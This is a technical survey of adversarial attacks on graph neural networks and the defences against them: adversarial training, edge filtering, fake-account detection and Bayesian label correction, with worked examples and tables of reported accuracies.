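| Amazon Photo | 93.14% | 46.71% | 52.50% | 12% |
| Coauthor | 92.01% | 42.85% | 62.18% | 39% |

The attack changed features as well as edges (20 feature changes and 2 edge changes on the citation graphs), so the damage can't be attributed to edges alone. The defence was also much weaker than the procedure above. Zhuang and Al Hasan generated one batch of attacked nodes, equal to 10% of the number of victims, gave them labels predicted by the model, and retrained once. The table is therefore poor evidence about repeated adversarial training.

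Xu and colleagues had already run the repeated version in 2019, using PGD as the attack, and reported better robustness. Gosch and colleagues found that most of this gain came from self-training, which Xu and colleagues had used alongside training on attacked graphs. In self-training, one model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels for the rest. A second model then trains on all the nodes, using these predictions as pseudo-labels.

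In a transductive experiment, the second model therefore trains on the first model's clean-graph predictions for the test nodes. When Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of the two methods on Cora, self-training alone gave a GCN most of its robustness, and adversarial training added only slightly more. Without self-training, adversarial training could make the model less robust.

### Robustness by memorising the graph

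In a transductive test, a model that has memorised the clean graph looks perfectly robust. Gosch and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can't improve on such a model if its error on the clean graph is as low as possible. An attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so a model's error under attack can't be lower than its clean error, and memorising makes the two equal.

Ordinary training can reach nearly the same solution. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a flexible network, on transductive Cora with self-training and an attack budget equal to the number of edges. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack with the same budget. The network had learned to match each node's features to its pseudo-label, so it did not need the edges.

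Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used the transductive setting. Their own main experiments are inductive, usually with 10% of the nodes as the test set. Self-training is fair in the inductive setting because the pseudo-labels belong only to training nodes. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark still uses the transductive setting for both evasion and poisoning, even though a model that stored the clean graph would get a perfect score on the evasion tests.

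### Letting the model choose how far to trust its neighbours

A GCN has a fixed rule for weighting neighbours, so adversarial training can adjust how it reads features but not how much it relies on edges. GPRGNN can adjust both. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features into class scores H, and the model then computes

softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H)

Here Â is the normalised adjacency matrix, and multiplying by it k times brings in scores from nodes up to k links away. The softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Training sets the coefficients γ along with the other weights, which is why Gosch and colleagues call this learnable diffusion. If only γ₀ is nonzero, the model ignores the graph's edges. APPNP, an older network, has the same form with fixed coefficients, while ChebNetII learns the coefficients of a different family of polynomials.

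A simplified model with two coefficients, γ₀ for a node's own score and γ₁ for its neighbours' average, shows how adversarial training could help. Suppose a positive total gives the correct class, and an attacked node has a score of +1 from its own features while its neighbours now average −0.5. With γ₀ = 0.25 and γ₁ = 0.75, the total is −0.125 and the prediction is wrong. With both at 0.5, the total is +0.25 and the prediction is right. Suppose also that an untouched node with misleading text has a score of −0.2 while its neighbours average +0.6. Both settings classify it correctly, but a model that ignored edges would not. Adversarial training can search for coefficients that work for both kinds of node.

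### Limits on changes at each node

An attack budget set for the whole graph leaves low-degree nodes badly exposed. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, and when Gosch and colleagues used PR-BCD to attack a GCN on that dataset, many of the nodes it caused the GCN to misclassify had received more edge changes than they originally had edges. Earlier work on synthetic graphs by some of the same researchers found that changing more edges than a node has usually changes its correct label, so training on such nodes amounts to training on wrong labels.

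Their attack LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent) also limits the number of edge changes at each node, normally to half the node's degree, rounded down. It updates the candidate changes as PR-BCD does, then sorts them from most to least promising. It accepts a change only if it fits within the total budget and the limits of both nodes. A node with two or three edges can take part in one change, and a node with thirty edges in fifteen.

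The attacker can't add or remove edges at a node that has only one, and so can't attach that node to a target as a heavily weighted new neighbour.

The limit changes what the model learns. After training with PR-BCD, GPRGNN's largest coefficients were γ₀ and γ₂, while those for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Two steps along the edges can lead back to the starting node, so the model was mostly using each node's own features. After training with LR-BCD, it still used each node's neighbours.

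But real attackers don't have to respect the limit. Someone with a new account and one contact can add twenty more, and LR-BCD never generates such a case for training. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to find the best limit and leave the choice to experts in each application.

### How much of the gain comes from adversarial training

The inductive results of Gosch and colleagues let us separate the effects of architecture, self-training and adversarial training. The table gives accuracy after a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, or roughly 200 edge changes for about 280 test nodes on Cora-ML. The last column includes self-training.

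| Dataset | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 44.1% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 38.0% | 46.6% | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| Citeseer | 38.0% | 45.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| Pubmed | 39.3% | 42.7% | 50.8% | 68.8% |

Adversarial training adds between 5.5 and 18 points to the accuracy achieved by self-training. On Cora and Citeseer, this gain is smaller than the gain from self-training, and comparing the last column with a plain GCN makes it look much larger. For a GCN, adding adversarial training to self-training changes accuracy by between −1.7 and +2.4 points, which is within the noise of an average over three random splits. The weak early results were therefore partly due to the architecture as well as the crude training methods.

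Gosch and colleagues also report certificates, proofs that no change within a stated budget can alter a prediction. On Citeseer, GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD made correct predictions that were certified against any three added edges for 69.1% of test nodes, compared with 1.7% for a standard GCN.

These certificates apply to a majority vote over random copies of the graph, each made by dropping 60% of the edges and adding 1% of the missing ones. With about 2,100 nodes, this gives each node around 21 random neighbours, compared with an average of 3.5 real ones in the original graph. The GCN's vote is right for only 38.3% of nodes even before any attack. A model that largely ignores edges would do well on this test, so GPRGNN's high score doesn't show that it uses edges safely.

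### The cost in accuracy and computing

Gosch and colleagues stress that robustness need not reduce accuracy on clean graphs. On the four citation graphs above, their adversarially trained GPRGNN matches or beats a standard GCN before any attack, but on Squirrel its accuracy is about 38%, compared with the GCN's 42%. Compared with a self-trained GPRGNN, PR-BCD training lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points on Cora, 2.1 on Cora-ML and 1.1 on Citeseer, but raises it by 1.3 on Pubmed.

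*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) reports similar results from a separate test on inductive Cora. Compared with self-training alone, PR-BCD training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a 25% attack from 51.8% to 61.1% and lowered its clean accuracy from 81.1% to 79.5%. For a GCN, clean accuracy fell from 82.5% to 80.3% and robustness did not improve.

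Lee and Park explain the loss of clean accuracy by splitting the training objective into two parts. The model learns to be accurate on clean data from nodes with no changes nearby, and to withstand attacks from nodes with changes nearby. A larger training budget leaves fewer nodes in the first group, so most researchers keep the budget low, which limits the robustness they can achieve. This account fits a two-layer GCN better than GPRGNN, which uses information from nodes up to ten links away. In a connected citation graph, nearly every node is within ten links of a change, yet GPRGNN lost less clean accuracy than the GCN.

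Their alternative is to train the classifier normally and train a second model to repair the graph before classification. With this repair, GPRGNN kept 64.2% accuracy under a 50% attack, compared with 48.5% after adversarial training. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tested the same repair model on other attacks and found it sometimes competitive but inconsistent across datasets.

Not every study finds a loss of clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) reports that its variant improved both clean and attacked accuracy for GCN, APPNP and GPRGNN. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) perturbs the values in the network's hidden layers, which can change smoothly, instead of the edges, which are discrete. However, a small shift in those values may not resemble the effect of a false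 edge.

Training on attacked graphs also takes roughly 40 times as much computation per round as normal training. Each round needs 20 attack steps on the training nodes and about as many on the validation nodes, and each step takes about as much work as an ordinary weight update. This is still practical on fairly large graphs. On the citation graph with 169,000 nodes, Gosch and colleagues needed less than 20 GB of memory and about 10 seconds per round, or about eight hours for the maximum of 3,000 rounds.

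The benefit on that graph was much smaller. With a 5% training budget, LR-BCD training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a 5% LR-BCD attack only from 54.6% to 55.9%. Training with PR-BCD lowered the model's accuracy under a 10% PR-BCD attack from 50.3% to 44.4%. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure is responsible. LR-BCD training with a 10% budget worked better, and an attacker then needed twice as many changes to push GPRGNN's accuracy below that of a network that ignores edges.

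### When the real attack differs from the training attack

A defender has to choose a training attack without knowing what a real attacker will do. The results for GPRGNN show what happens when the two differ, again with a 25% budget at test time:

| Dataset | Training attack | Clean | Tested on LR-BCD | Tested on PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | LR-BCD | 82.5% | 70.0% | 60.9% |
| Cora | PR-BCD | 79.9% | 72.1% | 66.3% |
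| Cora-ML | LR-BCD | 83.3% | 74.4% | 60.8% |
| Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 82.5% | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Citeseer | LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |
| Pubmed | LR-BCD | 80.5% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| Pubmed | PR-BCD | 80.4% | 76.3% | 68.8% |

Gosch and colleagues use Citeseer to argue that a model is most robust to the kind of attack it trained on. On the other three graphs, PR-BCD training gave better average results against both attacks, including the one with local limits. Clean accuracy and the model's continued use of the edges are therefore stronger reasons than robustness to train with local limits.

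PR-BCD and LR-BCD are closely related attacks that both follow gradients. *EvA* instead starts with many random sets of edge changes, keeps those that reduce accuracy most, combines parts of them, makes random alterations, and repeats. It needs only the model's predictions and can target accuracy directly. On average it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, and it was also more effective than PR-BCD against a GCN trained on PR-BCD attacks. The robustness gained by training against gradient attacks is thus partly specific to how those attacks search. Training against *EvA* improved robustness, but not significantly.

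Results can be much better when the defender can predict the form of the attack. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains detectors that look for infected machines in network traffic. To hide, an attacker adds up to 20 connections from compromised machines to random others. For one botnet, adversarial training raised the average detection rate from 0.027 to 0.926, and training on a few added connections also helped against attacks that added more. Withstanding this attack is probably far easier than withstanding PR-BCD or *EvA*, because the attacker picks the other machines at random instead of searching for the edges that would do most harm to the retrained detector.

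## Can the attacker's edges or nodes be found and removed?

Adversarial training leaves false edges in place and adjusts the classifier to them. A defender can instead clean the graph by deleting suspicious edges, lowering their weight, or removing the nodes that made them. Most of these cleaning methods target poisoning attacks, so the defender has no clean copy of the graph for comparison.

### Deleting edges between nodes with nothing in common

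Attackers tend to link unlike nodes, and the simplest filter looks for exactly that. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, introduced a defence that later papers call GNN-Jaccard or GCN-Jaccard. Before training, it compares the words of each pair of linked papers by their Jaccard similarity:

J = M₁₁ / (M₁₁ + M₁₀ + M₀₁)

M₁₁ is the number of words that appear in both papers, M₁₀ the number that appear only in the first, and M₀₁ the number that appear only in the second. The defence deletes every edge with J = 0 and keeps the others.

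For example, suppose a paper contains the words "graph", "node", "label", "neural" and "network", and it cites a paper containing "graph", "node", "edge" and "cut". They share two of seven different words, so J is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the defence keeps the edge. If an attacker links the first paper to one containing "protein", "cell", "membrane" and "fold", J is 0 and the defence removes the edge. But if the biology paper contains "network" instead of "fold", J is 1/8, or about 0.13, and the false edge stays.

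A stricter threshold would catch that edge, but genuine edges can score just as low. Wu and colleagues examined Nettack's attack on a Cora-ML paper with three edges. The attack connected the target to two papers that shared no words with it, and deleted its edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113. GNN-Jaccard would remove both false edges, but it can't restore the deleted one. A threshold above 0.113 would have removed that genuine edge even without the attack.

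The rule came from an earlier experiment in which Wu and colleagues let a GCN learn a weight for each edge. After a Nettack attack, an ordinary GCN misclassified the target with 99.8% confidence, while the version with learned weights classified it correctly with 91.2% confidence. Most edges between papers with few words in common had received low weights. Deleting such edges beforehand takes less computation than learning the weights and adds no parameters to the model.

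When Nettack attacked 40 papers in Cora-ML, a retrained GCN classified 2.5% of them correctly without the filter and 60% with it. On Citeseer, the share rose from 2.5% to 77.5%. Accuracy on clean graphs barely changed, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although Wu and colleagues left the worst runs out of these averages. None of the attacks took the filter into account.

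### Keeping the low-rank part of the graph

GNN-SVD ignores features and works on the adjacency matrix alone. According to *GARNET* (2022), Entezari and colleagues proposed it after observing that Nettack changes only the high-rank part of the matrix. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The terms are ordered by singular value σ, from largest to smallest. The early terms describe broad structure, such as groups of papers that cite one another, while the later ones describe details, such as a single stray edge. GNN-SVD keeps only the first few terms.

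Take six papers in two groups of three, with every paper linked to itself and to the others in its group. An attacker adds one edge between the groups. Keeping only the first two terms changes the matrix as follows:

| Pair of papers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joined by the false edge | 1 | 0.56 |
| Same group, one of them touched by the false edge | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same group, neither touched | 1 | 0.97 |
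| Different groups, one of them touched | 0 | 0.21 |
| Different groups, neither touched | 0 | −0.11 |

The false edge loses almost half its weight, while the genuine edges lose very little. However, a genuine citation between the groups would lose just as much weight as the false edge. Discarding detail can therefore hurt even when nobody has attacked the graph, and *DefenseVGAE* (2020) reports that GNN-SVD does not always perform well on clean data.

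The last two rows also show that the graph is no longer sparse, because node pairs with no edge now have small nonzero weights. On Pubmed, the matrix goes from about 89,000 nonzero entries to as many as 389 million. *GARNET* gives this as the reason such methods are hard to use on large graphs.

### Learning the graph and the classifier together

Both of these filters clean the graph without checking whether the result helps classification. Pro-GNN, which Jin, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), learns a new graph S and the classifier's weights θ at the same time. Its objective is

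min_(S,θ) ‖A − S‖²_F + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖_* + λ tr(XᵀL̂X) + γ L_GNN(θ, S, X, Y)

S is symmetric and its entries lie between 0 and 1. The five terms have these jobs:

- ‖A − S‖²_F is the sum of squared differences from the graph received, which stops S from drifting too far from it.
- ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the entries of S. Penalising it keeps the number of edges down.
- ‖S‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it favours a low-rank graph, as in GNN-SVD, but with no fixed cut-off.
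- tr(XᵀL̂X) adds up the feature differences across edges, weighted by S and adjusted for degree. L̂ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from S. This term does gradually what GNN-Jaccard does with a threshold.
- L_GNN is the classification error on the labelled nodes.

The constants α, β, λ and γ set the relative weights of the terms. Training alternates between ordinary gradient steps on θ with S fixed and updates to S with θ fixed. Each update to S takes a gradient step, shrinks the singular values of S and then its entries, and clips the entries to the permitted range.

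*Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks through p-Laplacian* (Sirohi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) compared Pro-GNN with GNN-Jaccard on Cora. When Metattack changed 5% of the edges, Pro-GNN's accuracy fell from 82.98% to 82.27%, while GNN-Jaccard's fell from 82.00% to 79.10%. A version listed as ProGNN-2 had 73.31% accuracy on the unattacked graph. This is probably the version that finishes cleaning the graph before it trains the classifier. If so, doing the two together raises accuracy on the unattacked graph by almost 10 points.

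### Lowering the weight of suspicious edges

A defender who is unsure about an edge can keep it and let it count for less. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, do this inside the network, so that the weights can change from layer to layer. In each layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity s_uv between the current representations of node u and each neighbour v. The weight of the neighbour is

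α_uv = (s_uv / Σ_w s_uw) × N_u / (N_u + 1)

The sum runs over the neighbours of u, and N_u is the number of neighbours with nonzero similarity to u. Node u itself gets a weight of 1/(N_u + 1).

Suppose a paper has three genuine neighbours with a similarity of 0.3 and one false neighbour with a similarity of 0.1. Each genuine neighbour gets a weight of 0.24, the false one 0.08, and the paper itself 0.20. A plain average would give each of the five a weight of 0.20. Because each neighbour is compared only with the other neighbours, the weighting does not help a paper with a single edge. Its only neighbour gets a weight of 0.5 for any similarity above zero.

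GNNGuard also deletes edges. An edge has two weights, one from each end, and a small learned function turns them into a score. If the score is below a threshold, the edge gets a weight of zero. Each layer then mixes its new weights with those of the previous layer, because abrupt changes to the graph can make training unstable. In an ablation on the citation graph with 169,000 nodes, a GCN under attack classified 23.5% of targets correctly with no defence, 35.0% with GNNGuard without deletion, 40.5% with GNNGuard without mixing, and 42.5% with the full GNNGuard.

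Zhang and Zitnik compared GNNGuard with both earlier filters. Nettack attacked 40 targets directly, with a budget equal to each target's degree, and a GCN then trained on the altered graph:

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, no attack | Attacked, no defence | GNN-Jaccard | GNN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6% | 25.0% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 70.5% |
| Citeseer | 72.1% | 17.5% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 72.0% |
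| Citation graph with 169,000 nodes | 66.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 37.0% | 42.5% |

Zhang and Zitnik overstate this result when they describe it as restoring accuracy to about its level before the attack. They chose targets that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy under the defence should be compared with something near 100%. The first column seems to be accuracy over all test nodes. In another Citeseer test, GNNGuard scored 84.5% on attacked targets, well above the 72.5% listed for no attack, which makes sense only if the two figures are for different nodes.

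The gain over the undefended model can still be large, and it grows with the strength of the attack. When Metattack changed 5% of Cora's edges, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.6%. At 25%, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9%.

### When features mislead the filter

GNN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and part of Pro-GNN rely on genuine neighbours having similar features, but some graphs have no features to compare. Wu and colleagues, for instance, attacked a network of political blogs but could test their defence only on the two citation graphs, because the blogs have no features.

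Partly missing features may be worse than none at all. A new user with an empty profile shares no features with anyone, so J is 0 for all of that user's edges and GNN-Jaccard deletes them. The classifier then has neither features nor neighbours to use for that user. Zhuang and Al Hasan's LInDT test of missing information would create this situation, because it deletes all the features of the affected nodes.

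An attacker can also make a false edge look plausible, for example by creating fake nodes with suitable features. The node-adding attack in *GANI* (2022) reduced the accuracy of a GCN with Jaccard filtering from 83.55% to 78.35% on Cora. The five other attacks in the comparison left it above 81.5%.

Attackers don't need to change the features, since they can choose false neighbours that share a few words with the target. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found that successful adaptive attacks on GNN-Jaccard did this. Sharing a word is weak evidence of sharing a class, so the filter did not force the attacker to link papers on the same topic. The attacks' edges joined different classes about as often as the edges used against an undefended GCN.

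On graphs with low homophily, genuine edges often join unlike nodes, so a similarity filter would remove edges it should keep. Zhang and Zitnik therefore compare the nodes' positions in small patterns of edges, such as triangles and stars, instead of their features. They tested this on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, where a node's class depended on its position in such patterns. Nettack cut a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%, and the modified GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%. The test favours the defence because the defence compares the same property that defines the classes. The defence also has to count the patterns in a graph that the attacker has already altered.

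ARGS, a method by Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, removes edges and GNN weights in repeated rounds. It uses node features to prune homophilous graphs, and nodes' positions in the wider graph to prune the others. It also uses the known labels and the model's predictions for the test nodes. On Cora under a PGD attack, it could remove 48.68% of the edges and 94.53% of the weights and still match the accuracy of the full model on the full graph. An earlier pruning method that did not try to find false edges did much worse. With 30% of the edges removed, its accuracy was 6% below the clean level when PGD had changed 5% of the edges, and 25% below when PGD had changed 20%.

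### Edge filters in 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods refine these ideas. Sirohi and colleagues' pLAPGNN, for example, is close to a simplified Pro-GNN. It looks for edge weights that stay near the original graph while keeping the following penalty small:

Σ_(i,j) w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖_p^p

Here w_ij is the weight of the edge, and the rest is the difference between the two nodes' features, with each component raised to the power p. When p is above 2, a few large differences dominate the sum, so the method concentrates on edges between nodes with very different features. Sirohi and colleagues clean the graph before training a GCN on it. The cleaning takes 200 rounds, whereas Pro-GNN's joint training takes 1,000.

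On Cora, pLAPGNN kept more than 76% accuracy when Metattack changed 25% of the edges, 3 to 4 points above Pro-GNN. When Metattack changed only 5% of the edges, pLAPGNN scored 80.76% and Pro-GNN scored 82.27%. The Nettack tests used only targets with more than ten edges, so they are weak evidence of how well pLAPGNN protects typical Cora papers, which have about four.

Yongyu Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, scores edges by how a trained GNN treats them:

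1. Train a GNN and take each node's representation from its hidden layer.
2. Build a second graph that links each node to the nodes with the most similar representations.
3. Compare the two graphs through their Laplacians, L_X for the original and L_Y for the new one. The leading eigenvectors of L_Y⁺L_X, where L_Y⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L_Y, give each node a set of coordinates.
4. Score each original edge by the squared distance between the coordinates of its two ends. A high score means that the nodes share an edge in the original graph but lie far apart in the new one.
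5. Delete the edges with the highest scores, 20% of the total in the experiment, and train again.

The reported results for a GCN on Citeseer don't show a useful defence. Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%, the same drop that the strongest attack caused in the unpruned model. Under that attack, the pruned model's accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 66.2% for the unpruned model.

The attack was also very weak. It added 678 edges, and the unpruned model lost only 2.2 points. It linked papers to those of another class with the most similar representations, and a neighbour that resembles a paper does little to change the model's prediction for that paper. Wang also added the false edges after pruning, so the experiment did not test whether the score can find them.

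*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result. Its network uses "disentangled" learning, which here means giving each node three separate representations, each intended to capture a different reason for two nodes to be linked. A false neighbour that resembles the target in only one representation should do limited damage to the other two.

Within each representation, GJDNet compares a node with its neighbours by cosine similarity and discards the outliers. Suppose five neighbours have similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.4. The mean (0.32) is below the median (0.5), which suggests that a few very low values are pulling it down, so the method measures distance from the median. With a tolerance of 0.8, it removes the last neighbour, which is 0.9 below the median. That neighbour is only 0.72 below the mean, so measuring from the mean would have kept it.

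GJDNet also changes the final decision by drawing a sphere around the average representation of each class and leaving unclassified any node that falls outside all the spheres. In tests with 5% of edges changed, it rejected between 45.91% and 77.78% of perturbed test nodes, depending on the dataset. It's hard to judge how useful that is without the rejection rate for clean nodes.

Cui and colleagues compared GJDNet with older defences under an attack on the whole graph called Min-Max. These are the accuracies with 25% of the edges changed:

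| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.88% | 67.71% | 62.49% |
| GNN-Jaccard | 74.22% | 68.15% | 62.70% |
| GNN-SVD | 74.10% | 68.83% | 62.87% |
| SimPGCN | 75.20% | 70.01% | 77.14% |
| GJDNet | 77.70% | 70.07% | 68.00% |

In 2019, GNN-Jaccard protected more than half of Nettack's targets, but here it adds less than half a point. GJDNet does best on Cora, but on Pubmed it is 9 points behind SimPGCN, an older model that adds links between nodes with similar features.

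The filter is probably not the main reason for GJDNet's results on Cora. GJDNet switches it off for nodes with few neighbours, and the best cut-off on Cora was seven, well above the average degree. With 5% of edges changed, removing the filter lowered accuracy from 85.47% to 83.45%, but removing the part of training that shapes the spheres lowered it more, to 82.88%.

A language model could read the texts of two linked papers and rate how plausible the citation is, instead of measuring word overlap. This should help with the biology paper that happens to contain the word "network". But it needs the original text, and many graphs have only numerical features. Like any filter that works on content, it could also miss false links that an attacker chose because they seem plausible, and remove genuine links that seem implausible.

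### Finding fake accounts

When one account makes many false edges, it may be easier to find the account than to judge each edge. Security researchers have worked on this for well over a decade, mostly to detect Sybils, the fake accounts that one person creates in large numbers. Wang, Jia and Gong (2018), in *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification*, describe the usual approach. It starts from a small set of accounts already known to be fake or genuine and spreads suspicion along the edges:

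p_u = q_u + Σ_v w_uv p_v

The starting score q_u is 1 if account u is a known fake, −1 if it is known to be genuine and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the neighbours v of u, and w_uv is the weight of the edge between u and v. The calculation repeats until the scores p settle. If an unlabelled account has edges to two known fakes and one known genuine account, all with a weight of 0.1, its score after the first round is 0.1.

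This works badly if many fake accounts have links to genuine ones, because suspicion and trust spread across those links. Some detectors therefore use features to set the edge weights. Íntegro, for example, uses profiles to predict which genuine users have accepted links from fakes, and lowers the weight of all their edges. On networks where very many users have accepted such links, this lowers the weight of too many edges between genuine users. Wang and colleagues instead update the weights in every round, raising them between accounts that currently look alike and lowering them between accounts that don't.

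Wang and colleagues measured success by the chance that a random fake node ranks above a random genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. On a Twitter graph with 42 million users, the version of their method that uses the direction of links scored 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the best earlier method. On a Yelp graph of users, reviews and products, where the task was to find fake reviews, it scored only 0.62. They attribute the low score to the graph's average of only three edges per node, which leaves little structure to learn from.

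### What mistaken removals cost

Wang and colleagues also ran their detector on 3.5 million users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, using only 1,980 labelled accounts. They inspected 1,000 accounts sampled from the 100,000 most suspicious and classed 94.9% as Sybils and 4.3% as genuine, with the rest unclear. The Sybil figure includes compromised accounts, which made up 8.7% of the sample and may have real owners. Even without counting those, deleting all 100,000 accounts would expel about 4,300 genuine users. The team suggests using the ranking to decide which accounts human moderators check first.

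Detection errors do more harm when attackers are rare. In Zhuang and Al Hasan's LInDT test on Cora, 19 of 1,896 test papers make all the random links. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would remove 17 of the 19 and 94 innocent papers, so 85% of its removals would be mistakes. The innocent papers would get no prediction, and their neighbours would lose around 360 genuine edges, about 7% of the graph's edges.

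### Users who break no rules

Zhuang and Al Hasan (2022), in *Deperturbation of Online Social Networks via Bayesian Label Transition*, object to removing careless users, such as businesses promoting themselves. They argue that a handful of such users is hard to identify, and that a network can't expel them anyway because they follow its rules. Their defence, GraphLT, corrects the predicted labels without changing the graph.

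How hard these users are to find depends on the graph. Zhuang and Al Hasan's experiment gives each careless user up to 100 random links, as in the LInDT test. On Cora, where the average test paper has 3.85 edges, counting edges should reveal most of these users, but on a graph of Reddit posts, where the average is 492, another hundred links would hardly stand out. Their comparison included no method for detecting nodes, so the experiment doesn't test this part of their argument.

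Their second point is stronger. A Sybil detector learns from accounts labelled as fake, but a business with too many contacts can be real, and even a perfect detector wouldn't give the network a reason to ban it.

Edge filters offer a way around this, since the network can keep the user and ignore the links. Zhuang and Al Hasan tested two of them against the random links:

| Model | Cora | Amazon Computers | Reddit |
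|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, before the links | 83.03% | 89.58% | 93.61% |
| GCN, after the links | 27.80% | 85.14% | 78.45% |
| Pro-GNN, after the links | 25.96% | 56.39% | 85.25% |
| GNNGuard, after the links | 24.77% | 57.64% | 86.83% |

The filters helped on Reddit, made no real difference on Cora and did far worse than an undefended GCN on the Amazon graph. The Amazon result is odd enough to suggest a problem with their setup, so it shouldn't count heavily against them. GraphLT did no better on Cora, at 27.95%. Assigning every paper to the largest topic would score 30% over the whole dataset, slightly above all these Cora scores, so the models had probably lost nearly all useful information about the papers.

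## How does Bayesian label inference repair predictions?

GraphLT corrects predicted labels and leaves the edges alone, an approach that comes from research on unreliable labels. Suppose an annotator often writes "theory" on papers about probability. Someone who knows how often the annotator makes each mistake can infer the likely topic of a paper marked "theory". Zhuang and Al Hasan apply this reasoning to the nodes of a graph, combining a label and a prediction, both of which may be wrong.

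### Latent labels, noisy labels and the matrix between them

Each node v has a latent label z, its true class, which is hidden from the method. It also has an observed noisy label y, which can come from a person or a classifier and may be wrong.

The label transition matrix φ has one row per true class and one column per observed label. The entry φ_zy is the probability that a node of class z carries the label y. With three classes, a first row of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) means 80% of class 1 nodes carry label 1, 15% carry label 2 and 5% carry label 3.

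φ is unknown, so the model needs a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. The prior for each row is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameters α act like imaginary counts. Zhuang and Al Hasan set them all to 1, which makes every possible row equally plausible and acts like having already seen each label once in each class.

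The model describes how the labels arise in three steps:

1. Draw each row of φ from the Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the true class z of each node from P(z | v), the class probabilities that the GNN gives for that node.
3. Draw the observed label y from row z of φ.

With φ known, Bayes' theorem would give the probability of each true class:

P(z | v, y, φ) = P(z | v) φ_zy / P(y | v)

Bayesian label inference treats the classifier's probabilities and the noisy label as separate pieces of evidence. It assumes that, among nodes of the same true class, the noisy label doesn't depend on the node's features or edges. This is reasonable when the label comes from a careless annotator, but not when it comes from the same classifier as the probabilities, because the method then counts the same evidence twice.

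### Deriving the sampling rule

Since φ is unknown, the model averages over all its possible values. A Dirichlet prior makes this average easy to write down. Let C_kj be the number of nodes that currently have inferred class k and observed label j. The probability of a complete assignment of classes Z to all nodes V, given their observed labels Y, is then proportional to

∏_n P(z_n | v_n) × ∏_k [ ∏_j Γ(α_j + C_kj) / Γ(Σ_j (α_j + C_kj)) ]

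Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial and satisfies Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x).

The formula scores one assignment at a time, and there are far too many to score them all. For 217 papers and seven topics, the number of assignments has 184 digits. Gibbs sampling avoids scoring them all by revising one node's label at a time while holding the others fixed.

To revise a node with observed label y, compare the formula with and without that node. Placing the node in class z raises just one count, C_zy, by 1. In the numerator, this multiplies the formula by α_y + C_zy, because of the property of Γ above. In the denominator, it multiplies by the total of row z. Everything else cancels, which leaves

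P(z | all other nodes) ∝ P(z | v) · (α_y + C_zy) / Σ_k (α_k + C_zk)

The counts exclude the node being revised. The fraction is the current estimate of φ_zy, the share of class z nodes with label y.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a classifier gives a node probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three classes, and the node's observed label is 2. The counts from the other nodes are:

| Inferred class | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
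|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 34 |

With every α equal to 1, the update goes as follows:

| Class | Classifier's probability | Estimated chance of label 2 | Product | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (1 + 8)/(3 + 50) = 0.170 | 0.085 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.4 | (1 + 30)/(3 + 40) = 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (1 + 4)/(3 + 40) = 0.116 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

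The most likely class changes from 1 to 2. The method draws a class at random with these probabilities instead of always picking the most likely one, so the node still goes to class 1 in 22% of draws. If the draw gives class 2, the count for class 2 and label 2 rises from 30 to 31, and the method moves on to the next node.

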